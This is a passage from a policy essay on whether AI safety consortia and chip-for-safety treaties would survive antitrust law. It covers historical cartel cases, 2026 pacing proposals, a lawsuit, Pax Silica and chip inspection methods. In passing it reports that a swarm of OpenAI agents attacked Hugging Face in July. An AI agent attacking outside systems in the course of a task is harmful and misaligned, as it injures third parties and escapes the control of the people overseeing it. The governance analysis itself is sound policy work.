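- The owners no longer had to send all their river traffic through the association.
- The extra charge on local freight had to end, unless it applied equally to similar freight from farther away.
- A railway that disagreed with the association about admission or use could go to a federal court, and appeal.

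If the railways couldn't produce a satisfactory plan, the Court would order a break-up. The Court left the association's rates to the federal railway regulator. In 1924, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the decree didn't set rates and that complaints about them should normally go to the regulator first.

AI companies could share a testing laboratory on these terms. A supply boycott is harder to run on the same terms, because the association's only reason to exclude a railway was to protect its owners, whereas a safety consortium has to refuse some customers to be effective.

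### The dressmakers who ran their own courts

In the 1930s, American dress designers complained that other manufacturers were selling cheap copies of their clothes. They had neither copyrights nor patents on the designs, so they tried to stop what they called "style piracy" themselves. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Guild's 176 manufacturers refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. They circulated red cards naming the offending shops and white cards naming the cooperating ones. About 12,000 shops agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the threatened boycott.

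In 1936 the Guild's members sold more than 60% of women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more, so most shops needed them as suppliers. Textile makers allied with the Guild strengthened the boycott by selling cloth only to dressmakers who sold only to cooperating shops. An AI consortium would have the same structure if chip makers sold only to cloud companies that rented only to approved developers.

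The Guild registered designs, sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, and ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It audited its members' books and fined those who sold to red-carded shops. It also had rules unrelated to copying, such as a limit on the discounts members could give and a ban on sales to people who traded from their homes.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order to stop the boycott. Justice Hugo Black called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that trespassed on the power of Congress by making rules for commerce and punishing violators in its own tribunals. The Court also agreed that the commission could refuse to hear the Guild's evidence that its methods were reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, shops and customers. It added that companies couldn't use a boycott to suppress copying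 even if copying were illegal in every state.

An AI consortium could answer that a copied dress harms only the designer's profits, while a dangerous model could harm millions of strangers. That moral difference is serious, but the Guild also lost because private companies had given themselves the powers of a government, and AI companies would be doing the same.

### What courts have allowed since

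Lower courts developed the *Terminal Railroad* ruling into the essential-facilities doctrine, which can force a monopolist to share something its competitors need. In a 1983 case against the telephone company AT&T, a federal appeals court required a competitor to prove four things: the monopolist controls the facility, the competitor can't practically build another, the monopolist refused access, and granting access was feasible.

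The Supreme Court cast doubt on the essential facilities doctrine in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about access to a telephone network. It said it had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need to adopt or reject it. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage companies from building valuable things and that judges are badly placed to set the terms. But the Court distinguished *Terminal Railroad* because that case involved competitors acting together. It considered joint action more dangerous but easier to correct, since a judge could order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms.

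That distinction matters for Project Glasswing, the group of organisations to which Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published by aicentral, relays an argument from April 2026 that the project might break section 1. The argument is weak if Anthropic alone chose its customers, and stronger if the partners had any say in excluding their competitors.

Courts have also become less hostile to boycotts. Since a 1985 case about a stationery cooperative, they have automatically condemned boycotts mostly when the group has market power or controls something competitors need. Otherwise, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, a test known as the rule of reason. This helps a small group of start-ups with a shared safety code much more than it would help Nvidia and the big cloud companies.

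Courts usually give bodies that set safety standards the more lenient treatment, but the standards have to be written and applied honestly. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a widely used safety code for boilers. In the 1970s an executive of one valve company, who sat on the relevant committee, helped to arrange a letter from the society suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe. His company's salesmen then used the letter against the competitor. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. An AI developer that helps to write a test could similarly bias it against a rival's model, and outsiders would find that bias much harder to detect.

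#### Can a safety aim justify a boycott?

The most awkward precedent for AI companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument. Companies may defend a restriction by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition is too dangerous, because Congress has already decided that question.

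A developer that says "we must agree to slow down because racing is unsafe" is making almost the same argument as the engineers. An agreement not to release any model until it passes a security test is easier to defend, since developers can still compete to pass first and to build the better product. But the two kinds of agreement can overlap, because a test that takes nine months also slows everyone down.

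A fair hearing can also help a consortium defend a decision to cut a company off. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why. The legal duty to police its members might have justified this if the exchange had given the dealer notice and a hearing. The Court later made clear that the lack of a hearing doesn't by itself make a refusal to deal illegal. An AI consortium has no legal duty to police anybody, so its defense would be weaker than the exchange's.

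### How European law differs

European Union law gives companies a clearer way to defend an agreement on the grounds that it benefits the public. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the gain, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement by the makers of nearly all of Europe's washing machines to stop producing the least efficient ones.

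In 2021, however, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. A pacing agreement could resemble either case. It could take dangerous models off the market, or it could let every developer settle for the same mediocre safeguards without fear that a competitor would do better.

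European judges are wary of private safety policing as well. The toolmaker Hilti claimed that it kept other companies' nails out of its nail guns because those nails were dangerous. In 1991 a European court ruled that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products it considers dangerous when public authorities exist to do that. American permission for an AI consortium would not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

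### The proposals of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could cause a catastrophe. He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

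Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Amodei also linked his essay to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. A letter can pressure developers who don't sign it, but it gives the signatories no authority over them and no protection from antitrust law.

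None of the three steps asks chip makers or cloud providers to boycott a developer that refuses to slow down, but the second step is still legally risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. A writer in Lawfare thinks a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

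Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Some smaller technology companies share his suspicion, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

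Other officials thought the companies didn't need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical details of cyberattacks. A developer could use similar reasoning to justify warning others about a way around its safeguards, but the statement doesn't settle whether developers may agree on how fast to build or when to release.

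The companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. But a favourable answer would state only the department's own intentions, and customers could still sue.

#### The lawsuit

Four consumers sued six days after the essay appeared. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and it seeks an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint relies on public statements and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and his policy chief had confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

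The consumers will have to show that the companies agreed on more than the general need for restraint. Altman's agreement that the industry needs to pace itself doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular limit, and those weeks of work may have concerned only security. But if the companies did settle on a limit, it will be hard to dismiss the suit as a misunderstanding of a safety exercise. The suit also gives every developer's lawyers a reason to advise against further meetings.

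#### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These commitments concern the signatories' own conduct and give nobody a right to refuse chips to an outsider.

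Because Nvidia signed, a stronger version could have it sell only to companies that accept the same audits. The president's approval wouldn't make such an arrangement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had coordinated purchases to raise petrol prices, holding that officials' knowledge and approval couldn't replace permission from Congress.

#### The turn to legislation

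By November, Amodei was calling for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, measures to pace the frontier, and speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI. It also reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Legislation avoids most of the antitrust problem, because developers don't conspire with one another by obeying the same statute. They may also lobby for it together, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railways could campaign jointly for laws against lorry companies.

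One objection to these consortia is that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But the content of the rule matters more than Amodei's motives, because a leading company would benefit if the companies behind it also had to slow down, whether or not its proposal was sincere. The antitrust debate continued in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was enough.

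### Building a consortium that outsiders could accept

A consortium would improve safety mainly by binding its own members. OpenAI, which would presumably help run it, was responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, and refusing to supply outsiders wouldn't have prevented that. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the danger, and a company can invite them in without any agreement with its competitors. Refusing to supply outsiders adds much less safety as long as the members have the most capable models. It would matter more if a well-funded newcomer were about to train a frontier model with no safeguards, though a Chinese developer with its own supply of chips could still ignore the refusal.

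The obvious protection for newcomers is open membership, as in St Louis. Any developer that meets the security requirements should be able to join on the same terms as the founders, and a developer that doesn't want to join should be able to take the same tests. A permanent team of evaluators is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a company of thirty people, so the rules could exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier, or set fees according to each developer's size.

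Open membership keeps rivals from being left out, but it makes it more likely that customers will have nobody else to turn to. If every developer joins and all of them agree to release a new model only once a year, for example, customers can't switch to a developer that releases models more often. To guard against this, the consortium should set only the safety conditions that a model has to meet, and have no say over prices, customers or release dates. That would rule out a common speed limit, the simplest kind of pacing agreement, so a legislature should impose one if it is necessary.

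Outside judges would keep members from deciding their competitors' cases. The Guild's appeal tribunal lacked this protection because the Guild ran it. Ball suggests an independent intermediary because developers who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law. The same body could run the tests and keep each developer's secrets from the others. Cloud executives shouldn't sit on it either. Microsoft, for example, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral, so it could profit from a decision to refuse computing power to one of OpenAI's rivals.

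Public rules would make it harder for a consortium to drift from safety into commerce, as the Guild did with its rules on discounts. They would also let outsiders object when a standard is too weak. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) calls even the safety standard that Anthropic wants to lead the industry to "woefully inadequate". A consortium could publish its thresholds, its refusals and the general reasons for them, while withholding test details that could help a developer cheat.

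None of these features would give the consortium permission to govern people who never agreed to it. Congress could give it that permission within the United States, as it has for a private regulator in finance. Under federal law, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority polices American stockbrokers and can bar them from the business. A barred broker can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court.

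## Coalitions and treaties that would trade chips for safety rules

Congress can let a private body police American developers, but giving that body authority over a laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai would take an agreement between states. Several researchers have proposed one in which the countries that control the chip supply chain would sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate dangerous AI. They borrowed much of the idea from nuclear energy, where states have traded technology for inspections since the 1950s.

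### The nuclear bargain

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan for giving them up. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

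Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb, destroy existing ones within three months and work out the controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to an authority that America's friends would probably dominate, while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans wouldn't disarm in return for a promise that nobody could check. They also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it couldn't work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

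President Eisenhower proposed much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries with nuclear technology would share its civilian uses, and a new agency would try to keep anyone from using it for war. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with both tasks, and most countries had something to gain from joining.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 explicitly traded access to technology for limits on its use. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and didn't have to admit inspectors, although they have since opened some civilian sites voluntarily. Article VI obliges them to negotiate disarmament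 in good faith but sets no deadline, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

Nearly every country joined anyway. India didn't, partly because it objected to a permanent rule that only some states may have the bomb, and partly because it wanted to keep the option of building one.

### The suppliers' group and India's exemption

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, the main nuclear exporters began meeting secretly in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to supply any country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless the IAEA inspects all of its nuclear activities.

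Many developing countries called the group a cartel. The treaty had promised them the fullest possible exchange, but the sellers met without them and added conditions that also protected the sellers' lead. Unlike an ordinary cartel, the group doesn't fix prices or divide up customers. It also had a good reason to act jointly, because an exporter that was alone in requiring inspections would lose the sale to one that didn't require them. But the charge is fair about who makes the rules, because countries that only buy have no seat, the members decide by consensus, and a refused buyer can't appeal.

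In September 2008 the group exempted India from the full-inspection rule. India had agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and repeated its voluntary halt to testing. The United States, which wanted India as a partner, lobbied hard for the exemption, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give in. Defenders of the exemption could say that inspectors would now see more of India's reactors. But countries that had given up the bomb to get the same trade could fairly ask what they had gained. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and didn't get it. India has since tried to join the group, but China has opposed this because India never signed the treaty.

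An agreement on chips would come under the same pressure the first time an important friend of the founders failed an inspection.

### Five proposals for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) asks states to commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting member states. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation. The rules would cover only models that could endanger global security, leaving everything else to national law.

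A year earlier, Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a government supervises its AI industry properly, as an international body already does for airlines. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The import ban would give a country that needs few chips but exports a lot of cars a reason to comply.

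In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes four institutions that could grow out of one another. Governments would regulate training runs above a compute threshold, and an International AI Agency would harmonise their rules and monitor the largest projects directly. A Secure Chips Agreement would then bar large exports of the best chips to countries that the agency hadn't found compliant. Finally, the United States, its allies and their companies could carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. Belfield thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the runs to technology companies or to one state.

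Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies, an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure the chip supply chain, delay its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing. A country would have to offer political support in exchange, which doesn't make its laboratories any safer. Amodei's 2026 pacing proposals put more weight on safety standards and on an agreement with authoritarian states.

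Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, want to stop frontier development instead of regulating it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban research that makes such training more efficient. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the safety problems.

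| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What compliance earns | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Member states, through the new organization | The organization, country by country | Trade with certified countries | Lost exports and possibly chips |
| O'Keefe | Member states, by negotiation | International experts, other members and national intelligence services | Chips and a share of the benefits | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
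| Amodei's entente | A coalition of democracies | Not specified | A share of the benefits | No chips, and a militarily superior opponent |
| Belfield | The agency, building on national testing institutes | The agency, remotely at first and later by inspection | Large imports of the best chips | No large imports until the country complies |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, with others added later | Inspectors, plus each country's own intelligence | Use of existing AI, and assurance that rivals have stopped | Export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the project |

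The proposals differ widely in what they would permit. Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while Belfield's extra scrutiny would start at 10<sup>26</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It would have been illegal under Scher and colleagues' draft but too small to require notification under Belfield's rules.

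All but the entente could work as a bargain over safety. Chips suit such a bargain better than nuclear equipment in that their production depends on fewer companies. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in chip production have one to three. The drawback, as O'Keefe concedes, is that chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium.

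### How an importing country would qualify

Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent his Secure Chips Agreement, because they had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi wants to buy 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. Its own good record wouldn't be enough, since the country has to qualify first. Using the measures Belfield suggests, the process might go like this:

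1. The Emirates pass a law that makes developers notify a regulator before any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and explain why it is acceptably safe. At 40% of their peak speed, the 100,000 chips could complete such a run in about a month, so the law would matter as soon as the data centre opened.
2. The data centre reports how its chips are being used, protects model weights against theft and admits auditors.
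3. Independent testers examine each frontier model before its release, and the regulator can demand more safeguards.
4. The International AI Agency checks that all this happens in practice and finds the country compliant.
5. The exporting countries license the sale, and a registry records where every chip goes.

If the Emirates refused, they would keep the chips they had but couldn't buy the next generation in bulk. A hospital in Dubai could still buy a few dozen of the new chips, because the agreement covers only large quantities. The Emirates could also change their mind later and be reassessed.

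Belfield likens a country that rejects the safety rules to a tax haven. States that regulate their own developers wouldn't want to sell chips to a "compute haven" where those developers could escape the rules. This is a better reason to refuse a sale than the buyer's nationality, and the buyer can address it by changing its regulations. Under current American policy, as described earlier, the Emirates got favourable licensing terms after promising to invest in American data centres. Under Belfield's scheme, a poorer country could get the same terms by regulating well, though it might need help to pay for a competent regulator.

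A bigger problem is that the United States, the seller, would be holding the Emirates to a standard that it doesn't currently meet itself. When Belfield wrote, a presidential order required American developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share their test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the current federal review is voluntary, under a framework that the public can't read.

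### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the coalition that governments have actually built, trades access for supply-chain security rather than safety rules. It aims to secure everything that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and to reduce its members' reliance on China. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*.

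Pax Silica grew quickly. The United States surprised many Indians by leaving India out at first, then welcomed it as a "co-founder" in February 2026 (Financial Express, *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*). Norway became the fifteenth signatory in May (dpa-AFX, *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). By the summit of 25 June there were 24 member countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, and 35 had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts the European Union and Taiwan in addition to the 24.

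Pax Silica's members seem to have been chosen for what they can supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) lists Australia's minerals, Japanese and Korean chipmaking, Indian engineers, and energy and capital from Qatar and the Emirates. It finds the coalition less concerned with restricting access to frontier AI than the Biden administration was, and more interested in making deals.

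The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not make membership or access conditional on any safety rule. Its signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but they don't define a trusted partner. They also agree that cooperation on protecting sensitive technology matters, without promising to test models or limit dangerous training.

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The declaration describes the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect, mainly from theft, hostile control and misuse that threatens their security. They also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on the security and resilience of AI that could in principle take up safety standards. According to WAM's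 *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), the participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. The Netherlands, which has authority over ASML, and Taiwan, which has authority over most of TSMC's factories, haven't signed.

The coalition has produced more declarations than projects. Its planned Panama scheme, Pax Pass, would speed up approved AI cargo and verify its contents. The first industrial hub is planned for a 1,620-hectare site in the Philippines, but as of mid-November the Philippine government had not signed the framework agreement, and activists were protesting the alleged displacement of farming and fishing communities (*Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026)). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported in December that there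 were still questions about the financing and oversight of a proposed $250 million fund and the $50 million Panama project.

Membership hasn't guaranteed access either. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos in June, Britain and Japan lost access too. Thirteen days later, with the order still in force, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told the June summit that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The next day, the United States published the rule that put Singapore on its list of countries with a higher than normal risk of chip smuggling. Singapore might well belong on that list, but the United States evidently didn't see the declaration as a reason to leave it off.

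Helberg has complained, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, that America's opponents use dependency as "a leash". According to New India Abroad, he told Congress that the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". Yet Ryan Fedasiuk, who supports the coalition, counts dependence as an advantage. In *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), he argues that countries which build on American chips, clouds and models will face switching costs for decades, and that these costs will hold the partnership together. They will, but a partner that can't leave also has little protection if the terms get worse. Fedasiuk himself warns Washington against treating partners as "vassals".

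Pax Silica aims to secure the supply of chips, which is reasonable, and it isn't presented as a safety regime. But it might build some of what a safety regime would need. Bean points out that Pax Pass could track cargo in real time and help enforce export controls, which is close to the chain of custody that Belfield wants for chips. The members would still have to agree on a safety rule to enforce.

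### Who would write the rules

O'Keefe goes furthest towards giving outsiders a say. He wants the countries that would receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and to be well represented from the start in shaping the whole agreement. He also wants procedures that discourage the most powerful members from acting alone. But he doesn't specify any votes or seats, and the chip-producing countries could still threaten to run the controls without everyone else.

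The IAEA's board offers a workable compromise. Some of its 35 member countries hold seats because they are advanced in nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the rest by region. An AI agency could go further and require separate majorities of chip-producing and chip-importing countries for any new standard, so that neither group could impose a rule on the other. This would slow decisions, and delay matters more for AI than for reactors, so the agency would probably need the power to issue temporary rules that lapse unless both groups confirm them.

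In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. Scher and colleagues reason that no agreement can work unless it satisfies both countries, and that a small council can change a threshold quickly when the technology changes. But Brazil or Nigeria would face sanctions, or worse, under rules that two foreign governments had written. The council could expand later, and Brazilians would benefit from the agreement if the draft is right about the danger. Still, a country that has never built a frontier model might reasonably ask for a vote before it accepts limits on what its universities may study.

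### Whether the founders would be inspected

The proposals aren't meant to exempt the founders. The first institution Belfield proposes is domestic regulation, and his agency would monitor the largest data centres, many of which are American. Covering the founders matters for safety as well as fairness, since a regime that inspected only importers would have missed the swarm of agents from an American laboratory that attacked Hugging Face in July.

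Penalties are harder to apply to a founding member. The exporters can cut off the Emirates, but it is hard to imagine them cutting off the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could do it together, because American chip designers need their factories and machines, but all four rely on the United States for their defence. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient towards their national champions, and that asking states to regulate their own military AI may be harder than asking them to regulate companies. He also expects influential members such as the United States to use intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement to find violations, including abroad, but nobody has comparable means to investigate the United States.

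Scher and colleagues handle this better than the others. Their agreement assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other, so each would inspect the other until it was satisfied. Either country could respond to cheating by leaving and resuming AI training, which gives both a reason to let inspectors in. The rules would apply more equally than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, at least between those two countries.

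Neither government is close to agreeing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and New India Abroad reported in a headline that a White House adviser "totally" rejects global AI governance. If the political will did emerge, Baruch's failure suggests that the order of the steps would matter a great deal. Importers would have good reason to refuse if they had to admit inspectors first on a promise that the founders would follow. A more modest start would be to open one large data centre in each of several countries to inspectors on the same day, which would also give the inspectors some practice.

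### What inspectors could check today

Some checks are already practical. Belfield estimates that a basic registry of the best chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a data centre has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them. If inspectors checked 300 at random, or 0.3% of the total, the chance that none of those 300 would be missing is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. They would have about a 95% chance of catching the diversion.

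A chip could also help prove its location. An inspector's server sends it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can't be much more than 500 kilometres away. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of milliseconds, which makes the check easier than he suggests. A slow reply is weaker evidence than a fast one, because network congestion also causes delays.

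Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Researchers have proposed hardware that could confirm how a chip has been used without exposing a company's secrets, but O'Keefe warns that nobody knows how well it would resist a determined government. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips for now, because remote methods are immature and an owner could decline to install an update. Companies will resist giving inspectors that access. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets.

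Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites, and after the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that it had also been running a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA then obtained wider powers to look for hidden sites, but only in countries that agree to them. AI starts from a worse position because, as described earlier, about 3.4 million of the world's frontier AI chips belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If 1% of those were as fast as H100s and somebody assembled them in one place, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three months.

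How much this matters depends on the rule. An agreement like Belfield's, which covers very large training runs in countries that mostly want to cooperate, could work tolerably well with audits of declared data centres, chip records and satellite images. A decades-long ban needs much more monitoring. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. That limit looks very cautious at first, because 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the proposed cap on training runs. But on the estimate the proposal uses, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so keeping the same margin would mean lowering the limit from 16 chips to fewer than one within three years.

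That is why they also want to restrict research, which they prefer to monitoring home computers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what these people were working on. It is far harder to verify that nobody is doing restricted research than to count chips. The paper acknowledges that such powers could be abused, but argues that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which would be worse for liberty than narrow restrictions overseen by several countries.

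### Whether the benefits would arrive

Under the nuclear bargain, the IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, but its technical help for poorer countries depends mostly on voluntary contributions. O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South think such programmes have fallen short of their promises, and argues that an AI agreement would have to offer more.

He lists subsidised access to models, computing power reserved for a country's use, training and cash, but sees a problem with sharing too much. A country that receives chips or model weights can leave the agreement and keep them. If it instead receives access to a model hosted in Virginia, the founders can end that access at any time, as America's allies found out in June. Hosted access is therefore safer for the founders to give, but less dependable for the country that receives it.

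An AI agreement could reduce the problem by setting up a reserve of computing power, similar to the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country in good standing can buy that fuel if its normal supply is cut off for political reasons, without asking the government that cut it off. The computing reserve could sit in data centres that an international agency controls in several countries. A member that obeyed the safety rules but fell out with the United States could then keep its hospitals' AI systems running. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, chips are outdated within a few years, so the founders would have to keep paying to replace them.

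Promises of cash are easier to enforce. The founders could deposit several years' contributions in advance and let arbitrators release the money to members that pass inspection. If a founder stopped paying, a member could have a claim on that founder's deposit. The member shouldn't be free to start dangerous training in protest, because that would endanger people outside the dispute. A rich state could still refuse to refill the deposit, but the missed payment would be obvious.

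### A veto for the least careful

Supporters of a founding coalition have a strong reply to complaints about who was left out. If every state has to agree before a rule applies to anyone, the least careful state decides the rule. It can refuse everything, or hold out until the others weaken the threshold enough to allow its own project. Every country would also have a reason to sign last, when it could demand the most concessions. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. If that is roughly right, a single refusal could make everyone else's restraint nearly pointless.

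This justifies starting before everyone has agreed, but not writing the rules alone, because the founders can give other countries a vote without giving them a veto. Countries outside a coalition aren't necessarily less careful than its members. India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was partly self-serving, but it was right that the treaty bound some states far more tightly than others. The least careful state could also be a founder, which could weaken the rules from inside even if no buyer had a veto.

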